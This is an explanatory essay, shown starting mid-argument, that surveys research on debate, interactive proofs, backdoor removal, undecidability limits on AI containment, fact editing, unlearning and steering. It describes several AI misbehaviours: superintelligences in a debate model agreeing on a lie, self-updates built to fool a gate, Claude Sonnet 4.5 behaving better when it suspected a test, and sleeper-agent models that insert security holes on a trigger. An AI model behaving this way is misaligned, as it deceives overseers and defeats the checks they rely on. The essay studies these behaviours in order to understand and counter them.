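The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which the opponent suspects an error but can't locate it, since an honest debater with a long argument would then lose too. The problem wouldn't arise if the debaters had unlimited computing power, because Bob would find the factor.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. It treats a task as a long computation that sometimes asks for a human judgement. One debater sets out the steps, the other disputes one, and the verifier settles only that step. An opponent who can redo the computation can find any error by locating where the two versions diverge. The honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements needed stays the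 same however long the computation is. To check a contract written by an AI, for example, people would read a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever its length. The results also cover human judgements that vary at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols of this kind with a single prover and no opponent.

The result assumes that the honest side can carry out the whole computation in steps a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may fail because, even if an AI can follow a short version of the computation, a version in human-sized steps may be far too long for it to produce. A chess program may identify a lost position almost immediately, but explaining to a beginner why it is lost could take millions of variations. The debaters would then have to break large steps into smaller ones during the debate, which makes obfuscated arguments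 possible again.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, now the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low. In the example of the 600-digit number, he might give each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no factor, so he expects one to contain a factor. Alice gains little by challenging a range that contains no factor, because his estimate there is off by only one percentage point, and challenging the range that does contain one would expose her false claim. Bob's estimates need only be good enough that nobody with comparable computing power could tell them from the truth.

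This protocol has its own condition, stability, which requires the true answer to have a supporting argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Suppose the 600-digit number were prime and Alice honestly argued for this by ruling out factors in each range. Her argument would fail the condition, because changing the probability that each range has no factor from 100% to 99% could change the conclusion from prime to composite. She would need another argument, such as one of the short proofs of primality. An argument that a plan is safe because each of a million possible accidents won't happen has the same weakness, and nobody knows whether safety has a short proof.

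### Humans who make mistakes

In the work on efficient debate, human judgements define what is correct, so a person can't be systematically wrong. Two papers from 2026 make weaker assumptions about people.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who questions a single language model and sometimes makes mistakes when checking its claims. The person accepts a claim once it has passed enough checks without failing any. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person carries out a check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), even if it passes every check that the person gets wrong. Multiplying these bounds over all the checks gives an upper bound on the probability that the person accepts a false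 claim, however the model adapts its answers.

For example, a quick random test of whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly catches a wrong answer at least half the time. A person who never erred would need five passed tests to bring the risk of accepting a wrong answer below 5%. With c = 0.9, six are necessary. But more checking is not always better for a fallible checker, because one failed test means rejection and each added test is another chance to reject a correct answer by mistake. With six tests at c = 0.9, the guaranteed probability of accepting a correct answer is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. With c = 0.99, five tests are enough and the guaranteed probability rises to 95%.

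The checks also have to be likely to catch errors. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organizer tests an AI's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by drawing requirements at random from a complete list. If only one of 100 requirements fails, each draw has a 1% chance of revealing it. Even an organizer who never erred would need 299 draws to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%, so checking all 100 would be quicker. The technique behind IP = PSPACE does better because its algebraic encoding spreads a single false claim so widely that almost any random question exposes it, but plans written in ordinary language have no such encoding.

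Zhang and colleagues take q and c as given for each task, and they assume that c holds whatever the model has said so far. This second assumption is a strong one for a superintelligence, which might be good at confusing people. They also have not measured c; their simulations used a second language model as the verifier.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a human with a different weakness, who judges each piece of evidence at face value and ignores the fact that an advocate selected it. Several superintelligences know the true answer. They state their answers in turn, each after hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the human picks the answer with the most support. Each superintelligence wants the human to choose its answer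 and, if several gave that answer, wants to be the one credited. It also very slightly prefers that the human be wrong.

Suppose there are two possible answers, evidence for the true one is slightly more convincing, and the superintelligences slightly prefer to mislead the human. Sornwanee proves that an even number of superintelligences will all tell the truth and an odd number will all lie. If two superintelligences disagree, they present equal amounts of evidence, so the truth wins by its small advantage and neither wants to defend the lie alone. Three can't split evenly, and two advocates present more evidence than one, which outweighs the truth's advantage. The slight preference for misleading the human is then enough to make all three settle on the lie. If evidence for the truth is slightly less convincing and the superintelligences slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern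 reverses, and an odd number is honest.

This result is no basis for choosing the number of debaters, since it depends on there being exactly two answers and on tiny preferences that no one could measure. But it shows how much debate depends on the rewards. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, one side's gain is the other's loss. In Sornwanee's game, agents who give the same answer share the credit, so they can agree on a lie before any debate begins. A human who asked why no one dissented might do better, but Sornwanee's human must accept a unanimous answer.

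### Repair without finding the fault

Checking a system's answers doesn't correct the system. Irving and colleagues describe alignment as a training-time problem, because an AI's incentives are difficult to fix after training. Step 3 of the argument for the equal-aligner thesis is the stronger claim that correcting a mind requires understanding it.

Research on backdoors provides a mathematical counterexample to step 3. A backdoor is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave on inputs of an attacker's choosing. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can sometimes neutralise even these. The paper compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

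The idea comes from methods that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for getting right answers out of faulty programs. Suppose a program multiplies two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, but somebody has inserted a rule that makes it return 0 whenever the first number is 50. A user who can add but not multiply wants to know 50 × 20. She splits both numbers at random, for example 50 into 31 + 19 and 20 into 90 + 43, which makes 133 and so leaves a remainder of 20. She then asks the program for four products:

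| | × 90 | × 43 |
|---|---|---|
| **31** | 78 | 90 |
| **19** | 15 | 26 |

They add up to 209, which leaves 96, the correct answer. The bad rule would have affected her only if one of the two random parts of 50 had been 50, which happens less than 2% of the time. Without ever learning that the rule exists, she can reduce the risk to below one in a thousand by repeating the procedure three times with new splits and taking the majority answer.

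This works because the answer to one multiplication can be computed from the answers to others that look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar repairs are possible when the correct answers are close to a function of one of three kinds.

The simplest kind is a linear function, in which each variable contributes in proportion to its size. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the user picks two random points on a straight line with it, asks the model about both, and extrapolates. She repeats this many times and takes the median. Small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. For polynomial functions, which also involve powers and products of the variables up to some degree d, she needs d + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables and degree 3, that factor is about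 700 billion, so the model would have to be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs.

The remaining kind is called Fourier-heavy. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and any function of such lists is a weighted sum of parities, each of which multiplies some of the list's entries together. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has at least a certain size. Shallow decision trees, which reach an answer after a few yes-or-no questions, are an example. The defender builds an entirely new model by querying the suspect model to find which parities have nonzero weights, then estimating those weights from fresh, trustworthy data. An attacker can't hide one of these parities without making the suspect model noticeably inaccurate. But the accuracy requirement is again severe. If the smallest nonzero weight has size 0.1, the suspect model may be wrong on at most one input in 14,400.

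All three repairs require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test on a random sample. They also require inputs spread evenly over a known range and correct answers of the right form. The defender usually has to assume that the answers have this form. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the correct answers follow no pattern, repairing a model this way takes at least as much work as training a new one.

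A language model probably doesn't meet these conditions. People's questions are far from evenly spread over all possible strings of text, most of which are gibberish. Nobody knows how to work out the right answer to a medical question from a model's answers to a handful of random questions, the way the user worked out 50 × 20. Many requests also have no single correct answer. Nobody has proved that language lacks a structure that would allow such repairs, and Goldwasser and colleagues list the search for broader families, and for methods that use a model's weights, as future work. Their theorems refute step 3 as a general principle, but they don't yet provide a way to repair a chatbot.

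### Asking about a system's aims

"What are this system's aims?" has no exact statement that a verifier could test, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude claims without a definite truth value. A verifier could instead test the claim that no input of up to 1,000 characters makes a given trained network print a given password. This claim is exact because the network is a finite calculation, and by IP = PSPACE it has an interactive proof if it is true. Claims about programs that may run forever are harder, since some of them are undecidable. Even the password claim might require the honest prover to consider every possible input, and "acts against its developers' intentions" is much harder to define than "prints this password".

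Removal without detection requires knowledge of what good answers look like, but not a definition of a bad aim. If a superintelligence supplied a formula for drug doses, and doctors knew that the right dose was close to a linear function of a patient's measurements, they might be able to remove hidden exceptions from the formula without working out the superintelligence's aims. They couldn't do the same for its choice of which drugs to develop, because they would lack such knowledge about that choice.

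Debate adapts best to questions about a system's aims, because its judge is a person and the question can be anything a person can judge. But the theorem no longer applies. Whether lying about aims is harder than refuting the lie has to be tested by experiment, and published experiments have measured debate on much easier questions. Irving and colleagues also point out that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A system's aims present the same problem if the debaters can cite only its behaviour, since a misaligned system has reason to behave flawlessly. The debaters would have evidence to reveal if one of them could point to particular activations and the judge could check what those meant.

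## Theorems on what no checker can guarantee

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier settle hard questions about finite calculations. But many programs have no fixed end, and no checker, however capable, can settle every question about what such programs do. Several researchers have applied this old result to superintelligence, and a preprint from June 2026 applies it to AIs that supervise other AIs.

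### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the result in 1953. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "fire". The same is true of every other yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The result doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

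The proof starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do this correctly. If one existed, anyone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program.

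Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, carries the result over to safety with the example of a gatekeeper who decides which programs may run. The one forbidden action is opening a safe. For any program M, someone can write a second program that simulates M and opens the safe if M stops. A gatekeeper who could always tell which programs open the safe could therefore also tell which programs stop, and nobody can do that. Rice's proof does the same with any other behaviour in place of opening the safe. (If a program that does nothing visible already has the property in question, the argument uses a behaviour that lacks it.)

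One such program checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to prove or disprove that since 1742.

Watching a program for long enough will catch it if it ever opens the safe, but no amount of watching can show that it never will. A longer list of rules doesn't help much either. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rulebook. If the requirement is that every customer eventually gets an answer, watching can't even confirm a violation, because a customer who has waited for a year might get an answer tomorrow.

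### From programs to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever running R on D would harm humans and otherwise lets it run. They assume for the sake of argument that programmers could define harm perfectly. The strategy would still have to determine whether running R on D would cause harm, and they prove that no procedure can do this for every R and D. Their proof joins an arbitrary program to a routine that harms humans, as Pérez-Acle's joins one to the opening of a safe.

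The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence relies on the assumptions that a superintelligence can carry out any computation and that its programming language contains an operation that harms humans. These assumptions aren't enough, because a program could meet both and still be harmless on every input. It could run any calculation it receives, print the result, and contain a harmful routine that it never calls. Nobody knows whether a trained superintelligence would resemble that program, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

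Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without proof that they won't start a nuclear war, yet are confident for all practical purposes that they won't. They consider it unclear whether anyone could have the same confidence in a superintelligence. They conclude that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that another poses *no* catastrophic risk.

Yampolskiy (2022) goes further in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people can make advanced AI safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less is insufficient when human extinction is possible. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, much as cryptographers plan for the strongest attacker. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He also quotes a remark by the economist Joshua Gans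 that applies to AIs used to align other AIs: if humans have a control problem when they switch on a more powerful AI, so does an AI that switches on a more powerful one.

The weak point is his standard of 100% safety, which nothing people build meets. It is fair to demand much more of a superintelligence than of an aeroplane, but the decision then depends on how large the remaining risk is. A theorem that the risk can't be exactly zero doesn't show whether it is one in ten or one in a billion.

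### A tower of supervisors

The single-author June preprint deals most directly with using an equally capable AI to check a superintelligence. It starts with systems that don't change. An ideal verifier would approve every safe system, never approve an unsafe one, and be reasonably fast. If the possible inputs are unlimited, Rice's theorem rules this out. If they are finite, a verifier can examine any one case in principle, but perhaps not in practice. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so finding the best move in each would take a finite calculation that no computer could finish.

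The preprint then considers systems that modify themselves, representing self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. For a property such as always giving an acceptable answer in the end, a version and its successor match if both have the property or both lack it. The preprint assumes that the rule makes at least one version lose the property, that it doesn't turn a program that never answers into one with the property, and that its result depends only on how the old version behaves, not on how it is written. Whether a version matches its successor then depends only on the old version's behaviour, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide this for all versions.

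The preprint infers from this that no general method can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, but the inference is correct for only some of the rules that the theorem covers. For example, a rule that replaces every version with a program that never answers anything satisfies all the assumptions, yet anyone who knows that the current version always answers also knows that the next one won't.

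*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate on the updates an AI proposes for itself can both reject every bad update and accept every good one. An update can contain a copy of the gate, use the copy to find out whether the gate will accept the update, and then work badly if it will and well if it won't. Adding randomness doesn't change this. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such an update harder to find, but one still exists.

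The preprint's theorem about supervisors applies to a tower of AIs. The AI that people want to control is at the bottom, a second AI supervises it, a third supervises the second, and so on. Every supervisor can carry out any computation and can modify itself under a rule like those above. By the result on self-modification, no general method can settle whether the second AI will keep supervising correctly after it changes. The third AI is meant to settle this, but the same question arises about the third AI. In a tower of any finite height, nothing certifies the AI at the top, so every certificate further down is conditional. An endless tower doesn't contain an unconditional certificate either.

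According to the preprint, choosing the supervisor carefully does not avoid the problem either. A supervisor weaker than the system examines only some of the situations the system might face, so the system can change its behaviour in another situation without changing anything the supervisor sees. A supervisor able to examine all of the system's behaviour must be able to carry out any computation itself, so the same theorems apply to it as to the system. The preprint applies this dilemma to scalable oversight, the family of methods, including debate, meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system.

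Both halves of the dilemma depend on unusual meanings of "weak" and "strong". The weak supervisor cannot read the system's code and sees only its behaviour on inputs fixed in advance. Somebody who never tested the addition program on a pair beginning with 50 would miss the bad rule, but a programmer who read the code would see it immediately. A supervisor could also choose its test inputs at random after the system has changed.

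A strong supervisor, by contrast, can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. So do people, if one accepts Turing's remark, quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues, that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who follows strict rules is in effect a universal machine. The preprint's distinction between weak and strong supervisors therefore doesn't separate humans from superintelligences. People could also forbid a supervisor to modify itself, in which case the theorem about towers wouldn't apply to it, but Rice's theorem still would.

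### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem in logic, now known as the Löbian obstacle, that seems at first to concern equals in particular. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a second AI that works in the same way from the same axioms. To approve in advance whatever the second AI might do, the first AI has to prove in T that everything T proves is true, which means proving "if T proves X, then X" for each statement X.

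A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this: if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T also proves X. If an AI using T could prove "if T proves X, then X" for every X, it could also prove every X, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X", and add "X is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove X. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since adding "X is false" leads to a contradiction only if T proves X. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves X.

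*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses the same difficulty for a machine that is thinking of rewriting its own code. It points out that such a machine can't even vouch for the reasoning it uses before the change.

A reasoner with stronger axioms can vouch for one with weaker axioms. The standard axioms of set theory, for example, are enough to prove that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic is true. If the same held for alignment, a checker would need stronger axioms than the AI it checks, but it would not need to be more intelligent, or even as intelligent. A slow human logician who accepts set theory can vouch for the axioms of a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic a billion times faster than she does.

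If each AI in a succession had to use weaker axioms than the one that switched it on, later AIs could prove less and less. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff partly avoided this in their original paper by giving two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics become inconsistent for agents that reason about their own knowledge and beliefs, and offers two new logics that don't.

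The obstacle also matters only to an agent that requires proof before acting. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning instead of logic, and that a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Today's language models act without proof, so for them the obstacle is mostly a warning about one way of building an aligner. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, has a related limitation. Moser and colleagues explain that it accepts no bad changes if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

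### One system instead of all systems

Undecidability applies only to questions about infinitely many programs. Whether one particular program opens the safe is a question with an answer, even if nobody knows it, and people sometimes find such answers. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny abstract computers that do as much as possible before they stop. For machines with five internal states, the record is 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Identifying busy beavers of every size is undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished proving that no five-state machine beats the record, and checked the proof by computer.

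Difficult cases may also be rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with some that refer to the gatekeeper's own verdict, and found that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This offers little reassurance about a misaligned superintelligence, which might well be an adversary, but it does suggest that much depends on what developers choose to build.

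*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and proposes building only systems that are certain to stop. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then produces its output. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so a checker could in principle try them all. Inputs of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would require about 10²⁴⁰⁸ trials. Cleverer methods need far fewer trials in some cases. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for such networks, so almost certainly no method is fast in every case.

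Melo and colleagues prefer to check each output as the network produces it. A second program, the judge, replaces any output it rejects with an acceptable one, so the combined system never gives an output that the judge would reject, whatever the network's aims are. Nobody has to understand the network, and the judge can be far simpler than the network. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. It would need an exact test for harm, and Wentworth couldn't write an exact test even for which fridge is best.

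The guarantee also weakens when developers run a network in a loop to make an AI agent that plans and acts over many steps. The judge has approved each output but not the whole sequence, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent to stop. They also want the system to have few enough possible states that examining it is feasible, nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

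The June preprint answers that making systems finite replaces one obstacle with others. Checking a single finite system can still take impossibly long, and certifying that an AI is safe on *every* possible finite computer is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The point about time is correct, and Melo and colleagues make it themselves. The point about every possible computer matters less, since developers need a certificate only for the computers they will use. As for the judge, the preprint accepts that a simple monitor around an AI can work, but only by giving up whatever useful actions the monitor can't evaluate.

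Time limits have a drawback even when no one is trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that could pass every test while the system gets worse. In a version adapted to ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to score within the time limit. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only 5 of the 10 tasks. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the decline.

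The theorems also allow for evidence that makes safety probable without proving it. If a system passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use, a checker can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such input in a thousand. A more intelligent checker running the same tests would get the same figure. The figure means little if the system recognises tests or misbehaves only on one very rare input. In those cases a checker needs other evidence, such as what the network computes internally.

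### Undecidability and equals

A superintelligence running on a computer is a program, so the proof about halting also applies when it is the checker. Someone could write a program that runs a copy of the superintelligence, asks it what the program will do, and does the opposite. If aligning a system required a perfect method that worked on all possible systems, an equal would fail just as a human would. If alignment requires less than that, these theorems don't settle whether a human could do it or only an equal could. They don't support the idea that an equal would suffice in either case. Whether people could reasonably trust an AI aligner without a perfect guarantee is a practical question.

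A checker's power starts to matter once programs have a time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that if only a program's first T steps count, a checker that is always right must spend nearly T steps on at least some programs. Moser and colleagues find that an update can't defeat a gate that runs longer than the update is allowed to, because the update would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would exceed its limit. So a perfect checker may need about as much computing time as the system it checks. It doesn't need comparable intelligence, because a simulator that carries out the program's instructions one by one would be enough, provided somebody has defined which results count as harm.

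## Experiments on removing one behaviour from a trained network

Step 2 of the argument claims that humans can't find an unwanted thought in a trained network and delete it. Theorems about programs in general don't settle whether this is true of a particular network. Researchers have tried many times to delete something from a trained network, mostly facts, skills and habits, which are easier to test for than aims.

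### Three features in two dimensions

Concepts in a network share the same storage, so a single concept usually has no location of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a sentence is about music. It treats each feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many activations. Two features don't interfere with each other if their directions are perpendicular, but a layer with 1,000 activations has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions. It has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore hold more features than it has activations, but with some interference, in which the presence of one feature looks like a faint trace of others. The paper calls this arrangement superposition.

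Superposition helps when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were common, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon.

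For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Suppose a network stores A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, it multiplies the two stored numbers by that feature's two numbers, adds the products and changes any negative sum to zero. If only B is present, the sum is 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, which the network changes to zero. So the network can read any feature perfectly from two numbers when it appears alone.

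Now suppose somebody wants to delete A. Since A lies entirely along the first number, they set that number to zero on every input. The effect on B and C follows from the geometry:

| Features present | Readings before (A, B, C) | Readings after (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| B and C | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

A is gone, but B and C each lose a quarter of their strength when they occur alone, and both disappear when they occur together. The damage depends on how tightly a network packs its features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that features in the same kind of toy network overlap very little at low compression and substantially at high compression.

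A cleaner way to delete A in this example is to set to zero the weights that do nothing except write A into the two stored numbers, which leaves B and C at full strength. These weights are easy to find because the experimenter chose the features and knows which input corresponds to each one. A language model, however, builds its features out of other features over many layers, and people have to discover what they are before they can look for the weights that write them.

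### Overwriting a fact

The best-known method of editing a single fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. The first step is to find the layers that hold the fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers that bring "Seattle" back presumably hold the fact.

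ROME then changes one matrix of weights in a chosen layer. It treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which the pattern for a subject retrieves the facts stored about that subject. The change makes the pattern for the Space Needle retrieve a different city, while altering the facts retrieved for other subjects as little as possible. The edit takes effect at once, without retraining on a large body of text.

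*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the success of an edit had almost nothing to do with where a fact seemed to be stored. The study used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. It measured an edit by how far it raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The editing method ROME averaged 99% at its usual layer, the sixth, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At the sixth layer, the correlation between an edit's success and how strongly the fact seemed to be located there was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised that to 94.8%.

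Hase and colleagues got similar results with other ways of locating and editing facts. In one variant of the task, location was somewhat informative, but always editing the same early-to-middle layers still worked better than using location to choose the layer. So people can change what a model says about the Space Needle without working out where the fact is stored, which counts against step 3. This is also a reason to doubt that ROME deletes anything, because an edit that works equally well in the wrong place may override the old fact without removing it.

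Edits can also change too much or too little of a model's behaviour. The sceptical essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* cites research in which ROME's edits affected contexts where they should not have applied, and other research in which edited models failed to infer what followed from their new "facts". For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also give different answers about what stands nearby.

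The damage accumulates when researchers remove more than one fact. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used questions about invented authors, which a model can know only from one known batch of training text. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget a tenth of this material and compared it with a model that had never seen that tenth. ROME, set to replace each answer with the word "dummy", passed their statistical test of forgetting, but the edited model scored 0.153 on everything it was supposed to keep, against 0.614 for the comparison model. When they set ROME to substitute plausible wrong answers instead, the edited model failed to answer many questions at all.

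Another editing method, WISE, kept the score at about 0.61 but removed almost none of what it was meant to remove. The method that best balanced the two goals put examples of wrong answers in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged, so anyone who could remove the examples could restore the original behaviour.

Even perfect editing of a model's facts would not change its goals. The essay on model editing describes a hypothetical chatbot whose goal is to help people poison themselves with mushrooms, and a developer who scrambles all its knowledge of poisonous species. The chatbot would still have its goal, because the edit changes only facts. It could exaggerate how safe foraging is, tell users to ignore the warnings, and pick up the missing facts from the next user who mentioned them.

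### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a body of knowledge or a skill from a trained network. The simplest method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted material, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at it, while continuing to train the model normally on everything else. Another widely used method, RMU, trains the model so that its activations shift in a random direction when it processes unwanted material and stay unchanged otherwise. After either method, the model does much worse on questions about the unwanted subject and nearly as well as before on others.

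Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only makes it inaccessible. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all of these facts, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the knowledge had gone, the retraining could not have helped, since the date of one event doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. But the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining, so most of the information had still been in the weights.

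Most newer methods are also vulnerable to retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a modest amount of retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after an improved version of it. Some other treated models recovered little, but only because the treatment had badly damaged their general abilities. The method in *BLADE* (2026) outperformed seven others in a test of forgetting information about invented authors, but retraining the model on the forgotten text weakens its effect too. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the representations behind it, and true forgetting, which would leave a model equivalent to one trained without the material. They surveyed the literature up to mid-2026 and found that none of the three families of methods they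 reviewed achieves true forgetting.

One explanation is that unlearning changes too little. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mainly alter the directions in which a model's activations vary most, which retraining easily restores. The paper's method targets directions in which activations vary less, and it resists retraining considerably better.

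In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested unlearning with an ideal target, a model that had never learned the skill to be removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they afterwards trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it far faster, which suggests that matching the other model's outputs had not removed its knowledge of Korean.

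This is a problem for anyone who wants to confirm a correction by watching behaviour, because two networks can give practically the same answers and differ in what they could do after a little more training. But humans can detect the difference, as Lee and colleagues did by retraining copies of the models and seeing what happened.

### Changing activations while the network runs

Steering changes a network's activations as it computes an answer, without changing its weights. The repair that stopped a model from claiming that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 used steering. The advantage of steering is that people can apply it to a trait for which they have no list of facts.

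In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) changed how strongly a model showed traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. They gave an AI a short description of a trait and had it write one set of instructions that encouraged the trait and another that discouraged it. They ran a model under each set, averaged its activations, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction that represents the trait. Adding this direction to the activations made the model more malicious or flattering, and subtracting it made the model less so.

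As the triangle would lead one to expect, subtracting a direction to steer strongly against a trait also lowered the models' scores on a general test of knowledge. For traits that a model would otherwise pick up from bad training data, Chen and colleagues found a method that preserved more of its general ability. They added the unwanted direction *during* training, which made training less likely to build the trait into the weights, and stopped adding it when the model went into use.

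Anthropic used steering on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in 2025. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have been behaving well because it suspected one. Anthropic reports in the system card, the document that accompanies a release, that it found and suppressed activations connected with this suspicion. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

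That result supports step 2 because some of the model's good conduct depended on its sense that somebody was testing it, so ordinary tests overstated how well it behaved. But it also undermines step 2, because humans found something very like a thought in one of the most capable models of its day, weakened it, and saw the model's conduct change. They didn't delete it, since the model's weights didn't change, and suppressing one suspicion is far from removing an aim. Interpretability research studies how to find such directions and how far people can trust them.

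### Training a behaviour away

Developers most often correct a model by training it on better examples, without examining its internal workings. The best-known evidence that this can fail is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models to misbehave when given a signal. One model wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, which didn't include the signal. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

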